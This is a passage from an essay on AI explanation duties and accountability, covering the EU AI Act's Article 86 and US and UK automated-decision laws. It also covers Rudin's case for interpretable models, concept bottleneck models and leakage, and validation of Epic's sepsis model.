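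A deployer can therefore give an explanation in good faith without being able to check it. The Houston school district was in a similar position with its teachers' scores. A deployer can reduce this problem through its contract, for example by requiring the provider to keep old software versions and run counterfactual tests when somebody objects. The AI Act does not make such terms a condition of buying the system, and a small organisation may lack the bargaining power to insist on them.

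AlgoSoc suggests that affected persons could get evidence more easily by asking a national court for the technical documentation, logs and instructions than by relying on Article 86. They can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. The authority can examine records that the deployer never had, but it needs a reason to start an examination.

### What "clear and meaningful" could mean

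BEUC, a federation of more than 40 consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must allow people to recognise possible breaches of the AI Act and complain about them. It should cover the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how they led to the result. It should also let people recognise when the system used biased data or nobody supervised it effectively. BEUC wants EU guidelines that encourage deployers to provide explanations without being asked. It also wants deployers that think they owe no explanation to have to give reasons for their refusal within a short deadline.

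BEUC bases this reading partly on the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet*, where the court interpreted the GDPR right according to its purpose. This is a good argument because, under the AI Act's own recitals, explanations should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC also argues from the word "meaningful", which appears in both laws, but this argument is weaker because the GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic involved, while Article 86 requires meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

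BEUC's proposal also depends on deployers reporting their own failures. A company whose staff approve every recommendation within seconds is unlikely to say so in a letter. Its records of how often staff overrule the system would be better evidence, but Article 86 does not mention them.

Computer scientists and lawyers have tried to work out which explanation methods could meet the act's requirements. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert identified who must receive each explanation and what it must explain. The researchers then translated each requirement into conditions on faithfulness, robustness (whether an explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly) and complexity. They recorded whether each condition was mandatory, desirable or unspecified, then ranked methods by their potential for compliance.

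A provider can use a ranking like this to help choose a method, but not to show that a particular explanation is faithful. The conditions are also the researchers' interpretation of Articles 13 and 86, which do not contain the word "faithful".

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared a broader range of laws in 2024, including data protection law, product liability and the duty of company directors to check expert advice. They concluded that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties and that existing methods do not fully provide them. The methods fell short mainly in correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches the model, and in estimating how certain the explanation is. An explanation that satisfies one law may therefore not satisfy another.

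Legal scholars who examined current explanation methods for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) found them hard to understand and poorly suited to exercising rights under the GDPR, though their views of the methods ranged from scepticism to optimism.

Even a clear and faithful explanation can be puzzling. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention research that found dog owners tended to be less creditworthy. If a lender's model used this pattern, "you own a dog" could be an accurate reason for a lower score. It would not explain why dog ownership should matter, but it would be meaningful in BEUC's sense because the applicant could object that it is irrelevant.

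### Can human oversight legitimise a flawed system?

Ben Green criticises laws that rely on human oversight of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, since they do not reliably recognise wrong outputs and may override correct ones. He also argues that requiring ineffective oversight makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use. It can also shift the blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who was supposed to supervise it, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

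The experiments with clinicians and lay people in earlier sections support the first objection. But people sometimes decide better than the program would, as the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial generally did. They may also know facts the model never received, and they can stop a system that is obviously malfunctioning. A law that didn't require human oversight would lose these benefits.

This reply shows that oversight can help, but not that it helps in every system where the law requires it. Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that a public body must justify using an algorithm, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public should then be able to review this justification. The proposal seems reasonable for high-stakes decisions, since an organisation can test its reviewers on cases with known errors.

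The AI Act only partly meets Green's demand. It requires providers to manage risks and test accuracy as well as enable human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which an authority could interpret as requiring evidence. But in the technical documentation, providers only have to assess which oversight measures are necessary. The Act does not expressly require them to show that reviewers using those measures catch errors.

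### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

Other jurisdictions have adopted rules for automated decisions in general. California issued regulations under its consumer privacy act, and the United Kingdom amended its data protection law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024. In August 2025, it postponed the law's start date so that legislators could reconsider the law, and later amendments may have changed both the date and the duties. The table describes the law as passed in 2024, with the start date set in August 2025.

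| | California | Colorado, 2024 law | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 30 June 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Trigger | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| Explanation owed | On request: the purpose, the logic applied to the person's data, and how the business used the output | After an adverse decision: the principal reasons, how the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data | Information about the decision |
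| Human review | A right to opt out, which the business can replace with an appeal to a human reviewer | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | A right to human intervention and to contest the decision |
| Must anyone test that the explanation is faithful? | No | No | No |

None of the three laws expressly requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful, although a false explanation may still be unlawful. Colorado's law comes closest to giving people what they need to know about an adverse decision, because it requires businesses to disclose both the principal reasons and how the AI contributed. A business would still have to choose which reasons to call principal, with the same freedom as a US lender writing an adverse action notice.

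California's rules cover decisions on credit and health care, but the state's privacy act exempts much of the data that other financial and medical privacy laws protect. As a result, many borrowers and patients who are refused will be unable to use the rules. The United Kingdom's earlier law prohibited automated decisions unless an exception applied. The 2025 act generally permits them with safeguards, but keeps stricter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

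In California and the United Kingdom, a decision can fall outside these rules if a human is involved in making it. A lender can avoid the duty to explain by having an employee make the final decision, even if she nearly always follows the software. California tries to prevent this by defining human involvement strictly. The employee must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Under British law, her involvement must be meaningful, which depends partly on the extent of profiling.

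Colorado's 2024 law and Article 86 of the AI Act are harder to avoid, because both can apply when a person makes the final decision. Under the other two laws, a refused applicant may have to show that the employee did not really decide, and the lender holds the evidence.

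## Are interpretable models or outcome tests a better basis for accountability?

The laws described so far generally let an organisation use a model that nobody can interpret, as long as the organisation supplies an explanation or involves a human. Some critics think organisations should instead use inherently interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow. Others think it matters more to prove by testing that a system works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

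### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for interpretable models on the grounds that a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful in some cases or unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the person who receives it can't tell whether her case is one of them. Afroogh and colleagues later applied the same argument to surrogates.

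An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a formula that includes race can approximate COMPAS scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

The dilemma is convincing for surrogate models but less so for counterfactual explanations. The statement "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a neural network without reproducing the network. Rudin considers such statements insufficient, partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person. But this shows only that they are incomplete, which is a less serious fault than being unfaithful to the model.

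She also makes two practical arguments. First, a judge has to combine a risk score with facts the score leaves out. The COMPAS score, for example, does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and judges who could read the calculation would know to consider seriousness separately. Second, complicated models leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of assessments with 130 factors will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of assessments with three factors.

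### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Rudin argues that readable models usually don't make many more mistakes than opaque ones on data such as credit files and criminal records, where each input already means something. Her theoretical reason is that limited data can't single out one best model, so many models will be almost equally accurate, even though they calculate differently and make different predictions for some people. She calls this group the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. She offers this as a possible explanation for why accurate simple models turn up in so many fields, and does not claim that one always exists.

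One example comes from CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules. It minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
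2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules made correct and false predictions at rates similar to those of COMPAS on the same county's data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models also performed as well as the black boxes there, and one she had helped build won a prize.

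The COMPAS comparison shows that COMPAS was no more accurate than a public model. It doesn't show that short rules can match a neural network, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. The FICO result is more relevant, but it comes from a single dataset.

Having many equally accurate models also creates a problem for a refused applicant, because some of them would have approved her, as in the earlier example of 100 credit models. If the lender picks a readable model from the group, she can see how it reached its decision, but she still doesn't know whether another model would have been right about her.

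### Networks that compare parts of an image

A scoring table for individual pixels would not be useful, so an interpretable image model needs larger units. Rudin describes prototype networks, which learn typical parts of the training images for each class, such as the head or feathers of a particular bird, and a measure of similarity between image parts. To classify a new photograph, the network compares parts of it with these prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight, adds up the results for each class and chooses the class with the highest total.

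A user can see which part of the photograph the network matched with which prototype. The network uses these matches in its calculation, whereas in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, software retrieved similar cases separately to accompany a diagnosis. According to Rudin, prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

But the network still calculates similarity in a way that people can't follow. It might match two patches of lung because both show the same disease or because both images came from the same scanner. The user knows that the match affected the output, but not which shared feature caused it.

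### Networks that name what they see

A concept bottleneck model makes its decision in two steps, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first step, g, turns the image x into values for a list of concepts, and the second, f, turns those values into a prediction. A clinician might choose concepts such as "clustered brown dots" for a program that detects melanoma. If f is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each concept contributed. She can also look for the dots on the patient's skin, correct the concept's value if the program got it wrong, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

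Somebody has to choose the concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) warns that accuracy may fall if the outcome depends strongly on concepts that nobody has listed. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that lists written by language models for pictures of skin included "warm to the touch", which no picture can show. They therefore extracted concepts from a network that had already learned the task:

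1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expresses the original network's internal values as a set of features, few of which are active for any one image.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, sees ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and gives the feature a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images.
4. The researchers train a new layer to recognise the concepts, and then a weighted sum that turns them into a prediction.

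The table shows accuracy when, on average, five concepts made up at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

| Task | Original network | De Santis and colleagues' model | Best competing concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 general categories | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The method improves on other concept models, but it would misclassify about 66 more of every 1,000 skin lesions than the original network. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, Antonio De Santis says that models people cannot interpret still outperform his. The concept layer also learned from GPT-4.1's labels, which no dermatologist had confirmed.

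In one case, the model misclassified another kind of lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model classified the lesion correctly. Unlike a heat map, this explanation showed which sign the model had got wrong.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

The concepts may not mean what their names suggest. Suppose two moles both have an irregular border. The model's first step could score "irregular border" at 0.81 for the mole that resembles a melanoma in other ways and 0.79 for the one that doesn't. The second step can then use this difference to tell them apart, even though the explanation mentions only the border. Researchers call this information leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes it harder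 to correct the model by changing its concept values. Rounding every value to yes or no reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. In an earlier method, software looked for each concept only in images of the classes it belonged to. With random words, that method almost matched the original network's accuracy while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. In effect, each word had become another name for a class. With their own method, real concepts gave more accurate predictions than random words when the model used three to five per prediction, but the two were about equally accurate with ten or more. Limiting the number of concepts therefore reduces leakage, but random words still did far better than chance.

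Other tests check for leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes predicting the result from the concepts least related to it. If the model's values for those concepts predict the result better than the true values do, they contain extra information. But a good score can mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs had almost no leakage because it predicted the result from the image instead of from its concepts.

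*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models perform substantially worse when every hidden route is removed and they can use only their concepts. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even without leakage, people can read only the final step, because the network's way of recognising each concept remains a black box. Concept models are therefore partly interpretable. Their main benefit to a doctor may be that they name something she can check on the patient.

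### The case for tested performance

The aspirin comparison in the section on liability also supports judging systems by their results. Convincing theories have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

Supporters of testing conclude that a hospital should judge a program as it would a drug, by whether it works for the intended purpose in patients like its own. If the hospital chooses a less accurate program because it is easier to interpret, some patients will go undiagnosed. In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and recommended thorough validation instead.

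Afroogh, Ghassemi and colleagues want the scientific community to develop protocols for certifying AI systems. Qualified experts would test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People could then rely on a system's record without needing to feel that they understand the system. Their criticism covers post-hoc explanations but not inherently interpretable models, so it is compatible with much of what Rudin wants.

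Developers usually begin by testing a program on old records. External validation repeats the test at organisations that did not supply the training data. In prospective validation, the program runs on new patients as they arrive, and researchers compare its output with what happens to those patients. This matters because old records can contain clues, such as an order for antibiotics, that exist only because a doctor had already acted.

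A subgroup audit calculates error rates for separate groups, such as women or older patients, since a good average can hide poor results for some of them. The auditor also has to choose the right outcome. Agyei discusses an algorithm that used health care costs to estimate risk and disadvantaged Black patients. If one group receives less care for the same illness, its costs will be lower, and a model can predict those costs accurately while underestimating how ill that group is. Monitoring means repeating the tests while the model is in use, because new equipment, a software update or different patients can change the error rates.

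### What tests found about Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, developed a model to warn staff about patients at risk. Researchers often measure such models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

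Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found an average of only 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values across studies from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Transforming sepsis management* explains that to find out how many patients the model will miss, researchers have to examine the threshold at which staff receive an alert. A hospital can't get this number from the AUROC. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a study of admitted patients in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases at the usual thresholds, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. If 70 of 1,000 patients developed sepsis, a model with these figures would detect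 about 23 of them, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

An explanation of one alert could not have revealed this. The model's first version was a type of logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, and this simple form did not prevent the problem. Epic kept the formula secret. Publishing it might have helped hospitals spot doubtful inputs, but they would still have needed patients' outcomes to find out how many cases the model missed.

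Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is much better than the first version, but performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff received many false alerts. The study recommends that every hospital test the model locally. Many health systems start using such tools without doing this.

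### Where each approach falls short

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case that is a problem for both approaches. In their data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network learned to rate them as low risk. A hospital that used this network to decide whom to send home could withhold the care that had kept these patients alive.

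A test on the hospital's records would not reveal the danger, because the predictions were accurate under existing care. With a readable model, a doctor could notice that asthma lowers the risk score and ask why. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model because they could see and adjust the effect of asthma. But a reader who didn't know about the intensive care might conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia, mistaking an association for a cause, as readers of feature attributions can. A supporter of testing could also reply that the hospital tested the wrong thing, because predicting deaths under current care differs from deciding who can safely go home.

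Testing is also harder in lending than in medicine. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had sepsis, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only the people it approved, so they can reveal mistaken approvals but offer little direct evidence about wrongful refusals, which are the errors applicants complain about. The lender could approve a random sample of people it would normally refuse and see who repays, but it would lose money on some of them.

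Even excellent test results don't explain a model's decision about a particular person. If a model is right about 95% of the loan applicants it refuses, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%, or which entry in her file counted against her. She can identify that entry if the model is interpretable, but she still can't find out whether she would have repaid. The table compares what the two approaches offer each user of an explanation.

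| User | Readable model | Tested performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Shows which facts the model leaves out, so that she can consider them separately | Shows how often warnings are false and for which patients |
| Affected person | Gives the reason and lets her recalculate the result | May show that the system works poorly for people like her, but gives no reason for her result |
| Reviewer | Shows exactly how the output arose | Shows whether the organisation had good grounds for using the system |

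A reviewer needs both interpretable models and outcome tests. An interpretable model helps the affected person most, while outcome tests are more useful for judging the organisation's decision to buy or keep using a system.

### Combining the two in a decision record

Rudin proposes that no organisation should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to search for that model and decide what counts as equal performance. Her weaker, more practical proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender that found no difference would have little excuse for using the black box. A dermatology clinic that found a gap of almost seven percentage points, as in the skin lesion test, could reasonably choose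 the more accurate network and publish its error rates.

Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* also argues that clinical AI should be both validated and interpretable. It cites a case in which IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended a drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although the drug is used only when it has. Watson supported the recommendation with a study showing that the drug was effective, but such a study could be sound and still be irrelevant to this patient.

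To investigate a decision like this, a reviewer has to know what happened at the time. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the degree to which every decision is traceable to a specific version of the model. That is much narrower than Bovens's definition, but it is a necessary part of the evidence. A useful decision record would contain:

- the input exactly as the model received it, including missing values
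- the software version, threshold and other settings
- the output and explanation, as they appeared on the screen
- the person's own view before seeing the output, if she recorded one, and her final decision with reasons
- the most recent test results for this use and for similar people.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, who later finds someone else's missed payment in her file. With this record, a reviewer could remove the payment, rerun the same model version and see whether the decision changes. The reviewer could also check whether the loan officer had noticed the discrepancy, and whether the lender's tests had already shown a high rate of mistaken records. These checks don't require an interpretable model, though a scorecard would let the applicant redo the calculation herself.

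A language model may write a different rationale each time it is asked, so the organisation has to store the one the person read, together with the request that produced it. Keeping more health and credit records for longer increases the harm if they leak, so the organisation would have to restrict access and set a retention period long enough for people to complain.
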